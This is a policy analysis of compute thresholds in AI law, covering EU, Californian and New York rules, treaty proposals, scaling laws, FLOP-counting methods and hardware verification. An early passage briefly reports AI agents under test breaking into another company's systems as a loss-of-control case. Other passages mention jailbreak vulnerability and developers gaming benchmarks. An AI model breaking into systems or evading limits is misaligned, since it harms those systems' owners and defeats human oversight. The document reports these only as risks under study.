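Standards bodies have made some progress on parts of the problem other than the definition. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisation, has approved the first standard from its AI committee, as part of a larger effort to put the AI Act into practice. Such standards describe how to carry out a duty, while the Act determines who has it. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is working on benchmarks. At its July summit, a Chinese state research academy launched a separate initiative to pool evaluation methods. Participants in a Brookings dialogue later that month thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents.

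The UN's scientific panel on AI is the broadest of these efforts, with 40 experts from every region. It published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's central worry, that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a standing tension, in which scientists need freedom from political influence but governments will use only assessments that suit political realities.

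The UN Scientific Panel on AI's first thematic brief, in September, examined how AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives the brief's definition of loss of control: people can no longer count on being able to steer an AI system that acts on its own, keep it within limits or shut it down. Governments could adopt that definition for one of the harms their laws cover. The panel also finds that the problem is moving from models to agents, so a definition based only on a model's training looks less adequate. The UN dialogue that receives the panel's reports will meet again in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate beyond that.

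### Thresholds in treaty proposals

Researchers and campaigners have proposed binding treaties, but no government has backed one yet. *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 survey, covers eight proposals. Four focus on verifying an agreement and don't specify a threshold. The other four set a limit above which training would be illegal. The lowest limit comes from Scher and colleagues (2025), who would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22.

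| Proposal | Licensing or monitoring above | Ban above | Time for 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | 12 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 | 4 months |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 | 32 years |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | 32 years |

(The times assume about 10^15 operations per second for each chip, at full speed. Real training runs would take more than twice as long.)

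The strictest proposed ban sets a threshold a thousand times lower than the most permissive ones. This gap reflects disagreement about how much AI development the world should still allow, and it is too large to result from measurement error. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2×10^25 operations to train, and Scher and colleagues would ban runs a twentieth as large. A ban at 10^27 would allow a run twice the size of Grok 4's.

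Proposals that set the same limit on total training compute can still differ in other ways. Miotti and Aguirre both propose banning training above 10^27 operations, but Miotti would cap the speed of computing facilities at 10^19 operations per second and Aguirre at 10^20. A data center running at the cap would reach the banned total in about three years under Miotti's proposal and four months under Aguirre's.

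The last column of the table matters because a treaty has to work against governments that cheat. According to the survey, satellites can reliably spot a data center with around 10,000 H100 chips by its cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or a hotel. A ban at 10^24 would therefore require inspectors to find sites that are very hard to see, and Scher and colleagues propose monitoring clusters of as few as 16 chips. A ban at 10^27 would be much easier to police, but it would permit far more powerful models.

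A single worldwide figure also could not serve as both a national and a treaty threshold, because the two need to move in opposite directions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the national threshold as one that should rise over time, so that it affects only a few frontier systems. A treaty limit would have to fall, because better algorithms let developers reach the same dangerous capability with less compute.

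Belfield proposed an international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, to harmonise national rules based on compute. Countries without a certified system of regulation would lose access to advanced chips. Belfield thought 10^26 had already become a standard. Two years later, no such agency exists, and the figure is a standard mainly in the United States.

### The American states and 10^26

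California, New York and Illinois share the 10^26 compute threshold and the $500 million revenue test, and a pending bill in Massachusetts copies both. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which legislators elsewhere moved quickly towards California's fairly mild law once it had passed. A Michigan bill is the exception. It uses only spending thresholds, covering models that cost more than $5 million in compute if their developer spent over $100 million on such models in a year.

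This convergence began in California, and the state's bill AB 1 would break it. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the bill would extend California's rules to more companies and to the development of models. The bill would narrow the gap with Europe, but at its threshold of 10^25, some companies would have duties in California and none in New York or Illinois.

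Legislators elsewhere might then follow California again. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, predicts that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. Congress could instead keep the 10^26 threshold and override such state laws by passing the draft Great American AI Act. Newsweek notes that the draft could conflict with some of California's new proposals.

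### Would a common definition be worth having?

The most obvious benefit for a developer would be a single compliance file. Much of the content already overlaps because of the four duties that CSIS found everywhere. But New York allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while the EU code allows between two and fifteen days, depending on the harm. A common threshold would remove doubt about who has to file, but the developer would still face different forms and deadlines.

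Another worry, that companies will choose the most lenient jurisdiction, applies much more to models used only internally than to models sold to the public. A company can train and run an internal model wherever the rules are weakest. But the AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it was trained, and New York's law applies to models deployed in the state. Moving a data center abroad therefore does little to avoid these laws unless the company also gives up its customers there.

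Common rules could also let one country accept another's audits. *G7 France* proposes that G7 members recognise each other's pre-deployment assessments of high-risk agents. Regulators could do this without sharing a threshold, as long as they trusted each other's methods. A model trained with 10^27 operations is above every current threshold, so its developer would benefit from recognition immediately. Recognition is difficult because evaluation methods are unsettled. Participants in the Brookings dialogue wanted more independent evaluators, but left open whether evaluations should happen continuously, before release or after the fact.

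Those who favour variety can point to American states, which CSIS credits with trying several approaches, including some that failed. But legislators have so far abandoned most of the unusual ideas before anyone could see how they worked. New York dropped its clause on distilled models before the law took effect, and Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. States that copy each other's compute figure also produce no evidence on whether it is the right one, though AB 1 would at least create a comparison.

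The risk of locking in a bad number is better documented. The 2023 order's temporary figure of 10^26 is now in three state laws, two federal texts and a South Korean decree. California would need a new statute to correct it, while correcting it in a treaty could require the consent of every party, and some of them might benefit from leaving it unchanged. A treaty could avoid this by giving an expert body the power to revise the figure, but governments would first have to trust that body with decisions about their own companies.

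Regulators can agree on terms and methods more easily than on a threshold, and they have begun to do so. According to Tanner and colleagues, New York and California have coordinated on what counts as an AI incident, so that reports from the two states can be compared even if their thresholds diverge.

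## Why do regulators use training compute?

Compute thresholds differ between regimes, but according to *Beyond Training*, all of them base legal duties on the operations used to train a model, rather than those used to run it afterwards. Regulators use training compute because more of it tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more serious harm. Developers can also estimate the amount before training a model, outsiders can check it, and small developers cannot afford enough to be covered.

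Heim and Koessler, who recommend compute only as an initial filter, make the standard case for it.

### What scaling laws predict

The link between compute and capability is based on scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A scaling law relates the resources that go into a model to its loss, the average error in its predictions. A language model predicts text, so its loss is low if it usually assigns a high probability to the actual next word.

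OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that loss follows a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by the same percentage. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* puts the cut at about 11 percent, or roughly L ∝ C^(−0.05), where L is loss and C is compute. A model trained with 10^26 operations would have a loss about 11 percent lower than one built the same way with 10^25. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

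Even an 11 percent cut in loss visibly improves the text a model writes. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* notes that GPT-3 wrote qualitatively better text than GPT-2 and seemed to capture concepts the smaller model had missed. Lawmakers care about this connection between loss and ability, which is much less regular than the one between compute and loss.

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall steadily while a particular skill does not improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article in favour of compute thresholds, gives an example from the development of GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. At about 2×10^22 operations, a five-hundredth of the EU's threshold, scores jumped well above chance.

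Some researchers think such jumps come from how testers score the answers. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right to pass. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80 to 95 percent, its chance of passing rises from 11 to 60 percent. A pass-or-fail test therefore shows a leap even though the model improved gradually. The article argues that pass or fail is often what matters, since people judge a self-driving car by how often it crashes. Similarly, getting nine out of ten steps right in a break-in to a computer network may achieve nothing.

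In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that the predicted fall in error rates can be tested. They argue that the further claim, that new abilities will emerge as error falls, cannot be tested because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. A regulator can therefore use a scaling law to estimate a planned model's average error, but not to predict whether the model will be able to help a novice make a pathogen.

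### From capability to harm

People can use many of a model's abilities for good or harm. A model that finds flaws in software can help the company that wrote it or help a criminal break in. Heim and Koessler add that more capable models attract more users, who rely on them for more important work, so a failure affects more people.

They also acknowledge that more capable models can be more accurate and harder to manipulate, which makes some failures rarer, and there is no data to show whether this effect is larger than the opposite one. The harm from deliberate misuse also depends on factors that training compute does not measure, including how many attackers there are, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well public institutions cope with an emergency.

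Capability is closer to a precondition for the extreme harms that frontier laws target than to a measure of their risk. A would-be bioterrorist can't get much help from a model that is weak in biology, but a highly capable model may still be safe if its developer guards it well.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a mechanism to pause AI development, gives another reason for making compute the main threshold. Testers cannot check for every danger an advanced model might pose, and a compute threshold requires no list of dangers. The argument is good when applied to large models, but a compute threshold does not protect against an unforeseen ability in a small one.

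### A number that is early, hard to evade and expensive

Developers budget for compute in advance, so regulators can act before a training run begins. Belfield suggests using a compute threshold to trigger an audit or other risk assessment at that point.

Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score, at least when a developer's methods stay the same. If the law used a benchmark, a company could make its model do badly on that benchmark without losing much else. A company that cuts compute gets a less capable model, which also reduces the risk the regulator was worried about. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual technical progress rather than evasion.

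Outsiders can check how much compute a developer used without learning many of its trade secrets. A cloud provider that rents out chips can record how long a customer used them without seeing the model's design or training data. If a developer owns its data centers, there is no cloud provider to keep this record.

The cost of compute keeps universities and most small companies below the threshold, but if the threshold stays fixed, this protection will weaken each year as compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at $70 million in 2024 and cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost about $10 million by 2030. To keep protecting small companies, lawmakers would then have to raise the threshold or use another method, such as the revenue test that the American states already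 use.

### The objection from Cohere

The best-known critique is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), which calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". At the time, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian company that develops its own models.

Much of Hooker's evidence comes from small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, she found a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters that scored below the best smaller model. She attributes the smaller models' success to better training data and techniques that improve a model after its main training run.

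These comparisons are based on parameter counts, but training compute also depends on the amount of data. If the smaller model trains on much more text, a twentyfold gap in parameters may be a much smaller gap in compute. The smaller model in each pair was also newer. The examples show that developers learned to get more from a given amount of compute, but they are weak evidence that compute makes little difference among models built at the same time with similar methods.

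It is harder to answer Hooker's complaint that no government had explained why it set its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 rather than higher or lower. Some harms, including toxic output and leaks of memorised private data, do increase with model size, but researchers had already observed them in models far below either threshold.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper for policymakers, focuses on how capability translates into risk. It compares a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by wattage, when the same wattage might power a refrigerator or flow through a dangling live wire. Similarly, a language model that searches a historical archive poses different risks from a similar one that summarises hospital notes. Cohere accepts that compute can be measured and that outsiders can verify it, and would keep it as one measure among several. But it worries that developers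 will keep compute below the threshold while improving their models in other ways, and that regulators will neglect bias and misinformation from models already in use.

### The reply, and what later evidence adds

Heim and Koessler replied later in 2024 that Hooker had paid too little attention to what a threshold is for. If a threshold only selects models for closer testing, they argued, a mistake has fairly minor consequences, and a developer can drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. They would leave bias, privacy and copyright to rules that apply regardless of a model's compute, and they think most AI regulation should not depend on compute.

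This reply works better for large, harmless models than for small, dangerous ones. Regulators can examine a large model and exempt it from further requirements, but a model below the threshold doesn't trigger an examination. Heim and Koessler expect other regulation to cover part of that gap. They also expect the relationship between compute and risk to change gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust the threshold.

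Later research has strengthened Hooker's argument that scale is a poor guide to specific abilities. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on whether the loss of smaller models predicts how well larger ones perform particular tasks. Performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 percent of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. This is stronger evidence against exact forecasts than against the general claim that larger models do better, because performance can rise without following a linear trend.

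Better forecasts are possible, but they require more information than total training compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard scaling formula. Because the network uses detailed loss figures and the accuracy a model has already reached during training, a regulator could not use it before training starts.

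The expectation of gradual change also looks less safe than it did in 2024. By January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were citing pre-training compute, the compute used in the main training run, as an example of how a proxy can fail. Developers were getting more of their gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and from extra computation while a model answers.

Some evidence also supports Cohere's view of risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that DeepSeek's latest models at the time were below California's threshold, although US government tests found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (being tricked into ignoring their safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests show that the strength of a model's safeguards, which its compute total does not reflect, can differ greatly between developers, though they don't show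 that DeepSeek's models could do more damage overall.

One of Hooker's objections no longer holds. In July 2024, she wrote that no model in use met the American threshold of 10^26, so the rule addressed only hypothetical systems. By October 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, outside analysts thought a few models had passed that threshold.

### California's experts and the cheap first filter

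Researchers still disagree about compute thresholds. The position paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some experts support them if governments design them well, some would avoid them, and others would use them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk.

In an expert report for California's governor, published in June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and their colleagues concluded that compute thresholds, "if … used at all", may work best as a cheap initial screen for companies that deserve more scrutiny. They advised against using compute alone, partly because it is a poor indicator of how developers distribute a model or how widely people adopt it. They also noted that different kinds of model, such as those for text and images, use vastly different amounts of compute.

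The experts had released a draft in March and received more than 60 responses. Some respondents defended compute thresholds and others wanted the draft to reject them more firmly, but everyone who discussed the thresholds acknowledged significant flaws. The final version was more critical of relying on compute alone. The experts saw more promise in measuring risk directly, through tests of dangerous abilities or evidence of a model's effects in use, but they found no agreement on which tests to trust and no reliable source for much of the data on use.

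Three months later, California's legislature passed SB 53 with compute as the only numerical test of a frontier model. The law resembles a filter in that coverage mostly leads to disclosure and risk assessment, but it has no second step at which a regulator could exempt a harmless model or add a dangerous small one. Legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law's entry in a database of AI legislation.

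### How compute scores on SB 53's own tests

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to weigh whether any new definition lets developers tell in advance that the law will cover them, makes coverage simple to determine, and allows outsiders to verify it. The June report had used nearly the same criteria to compare possible thresholds.

| Measure | Known before training? | Simple to determine? | Can outsiders verify it? |
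|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Mostly | In principle, but rarely in practice |
| Amount of training data | Yes, as an estimate | Fairly | Hardly, without access to the data |
| Results of capability tests | No, only after training | No, experts dispute the methods | Yes, with access to the model |
| Number of users | No, only after release | Varies | Partly, but hard for downloadable models |

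Compute thresholds are best at giving developers advance notice that a model will be covered. The main uncertainty comes from SB 53's rule that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and has no plans to go further. If it later adds 3×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1×10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model, perhaps a year after its first release. The developer can still foresee this, because it decides whether to do the extra training. Hooker prefers a threshold that moves with the distribution of models released each year. This would give much less notice, because a company's position would depend partly on what its competitors released.

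Training compute is a fairly simple measure. It is a single number, and developers already calculate it for their budgets. However, there is no standard way to calculate it, and Cohere points to awkward cases such as systems that combine several models. The choice of method can determine whether the law covers a model just below the threshold, though it makes no difference for a model at five times the threshold.

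Verification is the weakest of the three. Heim and Koessler describe how cloud providers could check a developer's figure, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all the regimes it examines rely on developers' own figures. None has an independent technical way to confirm a total or find an undisclosed training run. The California experts saw a warning in an earlier New York AI law, which let companies judge whether it applied to them, and many did nothing.

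None of the three questions, on notice, simplicity and verification, concerns danger, so a definition could do well on all of them and still cover the wrong models. The department must separately make sure that the definition reflects current science and applies to models at the frontier. Compute is most open to challenge on this requirement.

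## How is training compute counted, and who can check the figure?

Developers can calculate training compute from a model's design or from the hardware they used to train it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods and let developers choose. California's definition of a frontier model sets a threshold of 10^26 operations but doesn't specify how to count them.

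### Counting from the model

For most language models, developers can use a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting the next token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter. This takes about four more operations per parameter, because the computer must calculate how the error depends on the model's intermediate results as well as on its parameters.

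The amount of training data matters as much as the number of parameters in this formula. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5×10^22 operations. In another, a model with 600 million parameters was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3×10^23 operations, about 1.7 times as much.

Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token uses only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. For these models, P should count only active parameters. If a model has 1.6 trillion parameters and 400 billion are active, using the full number would give four times the correct figure. The Commission offers the formula only for some dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. Its more general rule multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations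 in each pass, which leads to the same adjustment.

The formula also leaves out the arithmetic a model does to compare each token with the others in its input. This arithmetic adds little to the total when texts are short but more as they get longer, so a developer that trains on very long documents needs to include it.

### Counting from the hardware

The other method needs no knowledge of the model:

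C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the share of that peak they achieved. Chips never sustain their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

The Commission applies this method to an image generator whose developer reported using 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, the total is about 10^23 operations.

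The developer knows its chips and running time exactly, but utilisation is harder to determine, and any error in it carries over directly to the compute total.

### A model just under 10^26

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4×10^11) × (4×10^13), or 9.6×10^25 operations, which is 4 percent below the American threshold.

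The developer then adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. If this takes a tenth as much compute as the main run, the total rises to 1.056×10^26. The model is now a frontier model under California law, but would not be if the law counted only the main run.

The hardware method can give the same starting figure. At 50 percent utilisation, 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, would perform 9.6×10^25 operations in 90 days. If the true utilisation were 53 percent, the total would be 1.02×10^26, and the main run alone would have crossed the threshold.

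These disputes would not change the model's position in Europe, where its training compute is almost ten times the threshold, but they also arise there for models near 10^25 FLOP.

### What the total must include

SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The definition on the California Department of Technology's website does not mention synthetic data, failed runs or distillation.

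The European rules are more detailed. The AI Act's recitals, which explain its articles, list pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as part of cumulative training compute. The Commission adds a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and it lists exceptions.

| Use of compute | California SB 53 | European Commission guidelines |
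|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Training a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts, unless the data is publicly accessible |
| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | Not mentioned | Excluded |
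| Earlier training of weights that the new model reuses | Counts when the developer modifies an earlier foundation model | Counts |
| Training the larger model in distillation | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Synthetic data could decide the example model's status even without reinforcement learning. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, because it doesn't need the backward pass used in training. If the developer used a model of the same size to write 6 trillion tokens of training text, that would take 4.8×10^24 operations and bring the total to 1.008×10^26. Under the Commission's rules, the developer would have to count all of those operations, including any spent on text it discarded, so if it generated 100 samples and kept the best 10, it would have to count all 100.

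Developers can leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to distinguish that data from other public data. A company could therefore lower its compute total by publishing its synthetic data, but this would also give the data to competitors.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. If the model writes eight answers to a question and learns from only one, nearly three quarters of the reinforcement learning compute goes into writing answers and the rest into adjusting parameters. If the example developer counted only the adjustments, its total would be 9.86×10^25, below 10^26. SB 53 counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes writing the answers, but the definition is not explicit. In Europe, the unused answers resemble discarded synthetic data, so a cautious developer would count the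 compute used to write them.

Under the Commission's rule, compute from a failed training run counts if engineers keep the partly trained weights and build on them. It does not count if they start again from random values, because the abandoned run has not contributed to the final model. SB 53 has no explicit rule on abandoned runs, but its reference to "the original training run" probably leads to the same result.

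Distillation is the largest exception in the European list. If a developer trains a large model with 10^26 operations and uses it to teach a small one, the small model's total does not include those operations. Any operations used to generate private training data with the large model still count.

### Modifying a model

In Europe, a model's lifecycle begins with its main pre-training run and includes any later work its developer does on it. A model that starts at 8×10^24 operations can therefore reach the threshold through updates, and the Commission expects the developer to keep tracking the model's total compute even after release.

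The count is less clear when a developer makes several versions from one base. Suppose the base took 8×10^24 operations to train, and three specialised versions each add 10^24. Each version has used 9×10^24 operations, but together they have used 1.1×10^25. The Commission's broad idea of a single model suggests counting the larger figure, while its rule about compute that contributed to a model's capabilities suggests the smaller one.

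The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider, with a provider's legal duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its documentation then has to cover only the changes and the new training data. The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines.

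For the example model at 9.6×10^25 operations, an outside company could use up to 3.2×10^25 operations to modify it without becoming a provider. That is more than three times the EU's threshold for presuming that a new model poses systemic risk.

A company often cannot know how much compute was used to train a model it downloaded. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the company cannot estimate the figure either, it must use a limit of a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A company that knew nothing about the example model's training would have a limit of about 3.3×10^24, roughly a tenth of the limit for a company that knew the real figure.

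California has no one-third rule. Under its definition, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. On a plain reading, a start-up that lightly fine-tunes a model trained with 2×10^26 operations therefore does not become a frontier developer, even though the model remains above the threshold.

The same wording may leave a gap when two companies train a model in turn. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and another adds 4×10^25. The model's total is 1.3×10^26, but neither company has used 10^26 itself, so the law may not treat either as a frontier developer. In Europe, the second company would become a provider, because it added more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

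According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. This rule would not have closed this gap, because the first company's model is below 10^26 operations and so would not have been a covered model.

### The lower European figure

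The Commission uses a threshold of 10^23 training operations to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate language, or to produce images or video from text. The threshold is roughly the amount of compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

The compute figure is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose, and what the model can do takes precedence. A system trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a model trained with fewer than 10^23 can be if it handles a wide range of tasks well.

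The two European figures also use different counts, so one model can have two correct training-compute values under the same law. For the 10^23 figure, developers count only the compute that directly adjusts the model's parameters, while for the 10^25 figure they count the cumulative total, including compute used to generate private synthetic data.

The guidelines date from 18 July 2025, and that version was still on the European Commission's website in August 2026. They are not binding, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

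### Low-precision arithmetic

Chips can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. With fewer bits, each number is less exact, but the chip can do more operations per second. An H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in 8-bit.

The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic therefore doesn't change the total for a given model and dataset, but the developer reaches it in about half the chip time. As developers move to lower precision, a fixed number of operations costs less to run, even if chips do not otherwise improve.

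Numerical precision is a bigger problem when an inspector checks a total from hardware records. If 25,000 H100s ran for 90 days at half their peak speed, they would perform 9.6×10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic or 1.9×10^26 in 8-bit. The inspector can't tell from chip-hours alone which total is right. Developers also mix precisions within a single run, so the inspector would need to know how much of the work used each one.

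The American laws count both integer and floating-point operations, while the AI Act counts only floating-point ones. A developer that did much of its training in integer arithmetic could argue for a lower total in Europe than in California.

### Developers report their own figures

In the EU, a developer must estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer sends the Commission the figure, to two significant digits, and describes how it made the estimate.

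The Commission accepts an overall error of 30 percent, so a developer can in good faith estimate 8.0×10^24 operations when the true total is 1.04×10^25. This allowance is sensible for a forecast, but it is three times as large as the reinforcement learning compute that decided the example model's status in California.

A developer whose estimate is below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, so the Commission may never see the estimates that most need checking. It can, however, request the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, which covers the model's design, training process, computing resources and energy use. Officials could use these details to calculate the total by both methods and compare the results. Some open-source developers are exempt from keeping this documentation unless their models pose systemic risk, so officials would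 have less information to check if such a developer estimated that its training compute was just below the threshold.

The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August. The office has also opened a whistleblower channel. An employee who has seen the training logs may be best placed to expose a false figure, since the raw data never leaves the company.

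### Estimates from outside

Researchers can apply the same formulas to public information, but the accuracy of the results depends on what developers disclose. Anyone can count the parameters of a model with downloadable weights, though they usually have to rely on the developer's figure for the amount of training data. For a closed model, researchers may have to guess both numbers.

Errors in an analyst's figures for parameters and tokens multiply, so if each figure could be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be wrong by a factor of four. With an estimate of 9.6×10^25, the true total could then be anywhere from 2.4×10^25 to 3.8×10^26. The model would be above the EU's threshold but could be on either side of California's.

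Even at the lower European threshold of 10^23 operations, many cases are uncertain. Epoch AI identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be, according to the technology news site The Stack. Such estimates can give a regulator grounds to ask questions, but they are too imprecise to prove that a developer near the threshold has broken the law.

### Cloud records and hardware checks

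How well an outsider can verify a total today depends on who owns the chips and how willing they are to cooperate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a feasibility study from April 2026, rates 20 possible mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". These are the ones most useful for checking a training total:

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
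|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip types, chip-hours and power use | Deployable now | Miss company-owned data centers and work split between providers |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job is AI training | Deployable now if users cooperate | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Power monitoring | Rough scale of computing at a site | Deployable now | Cannot tell AI training from, say, climate simulation |
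| On-site inspection | Hardware and records at a site | Deployable now | Takes much labour and is not continuous |
| Counters built into chips | Operations each chip performs | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
| Secure areas within chips | That a run stayed under a limit, without revealing the model | Needs research and development | Current versions do not work across several AI chips |
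| Cryptographic proof of training | That the stated process produced the model | Needs research and development | Protocols still at an early stage |

Cloud companies already collect the most useful data in order to bill their customers. Under one proposal the study describes, they would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. A developer could evade this by splitting a training run between providers, unless the providers pooled their records.

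Classification software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Those tests used ordinary workloads, and nobody has systematically tried to fool the software by disguising training as something else.

Counters inside the chips would be the most direct check. H100s already have counters that track operations, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's low-level software can access them. They might be good enough for a regulator dealing with a cooperative company. Where there is less trust, engineers have proposed using a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything the chip does. The study cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers had begun in April 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between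 late 2031 and early 2034.

In proof of training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with a record of the data used between them. An inspector reruns a few randomly chosen stretches of training and checks that each leads from one saved copy to the next. The developer would have to fake the whole history to be sure of passing, but researchers have not yet produced a version that is both provably secure and efficient enough for a large run.

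Even a perfect counter would not give the Commission's legal total, because it would include operations that the Commission excludes. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, and the Commission does not count this repeated work. Repeating every forward pass would add two operations to the usual six. A counter could then show 1.28×10^26 for the example model's main run, while the formula gives 9.6×10^25. SB 53 has no such exclusion, so a developer in California could not be certain which figure applies.

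An inspector would need the developer's training logs as well as the hardware data to identify which operations count. A company would find it hard to hide half of a training run from an inspector who had both. For a model 4 percent below the threshold, though, the uncertainty about hardware utilisation alone is larger than the gap, so the inspector would have to rely mainly on the logs.

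## Why does a fixed compute threshold lose track of capability?

Even if regulators could verify every training total, a fixed threshold would gradually stop separating the most capable models from the rest. Companies spend more on training each year, so ordinary models pass a threshold that only the leading ones could once reach. Better methods also let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so some capable models stay below it. Rising spending is a reason to raise the threshold, while better methods are a reason to lower it. Politicians have asked for both. France and Germany pressed the EU in 2025 to raise its threshold of 10^25 operations, according to the news service MLex, while California's AB 1 would lower that state's threshold to 10^25.

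### Too many models above the line

By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had taken more than 10^25 operations to train, and two had taken more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that those counts will rise to 165 and 81 by the end of 2028.

Kumar and Manning started from the total supply of computing power. One analysis estimated that the compute used for AI was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the record of past training runs suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, a choice they call subjective, and arrived at about 4.1-fold. They assumed that developers would use 40 percent of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after that. The rest would go to experiments, serving users and other work. They then divided the training compute between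 large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest accounted for about 90 percent of training compute.

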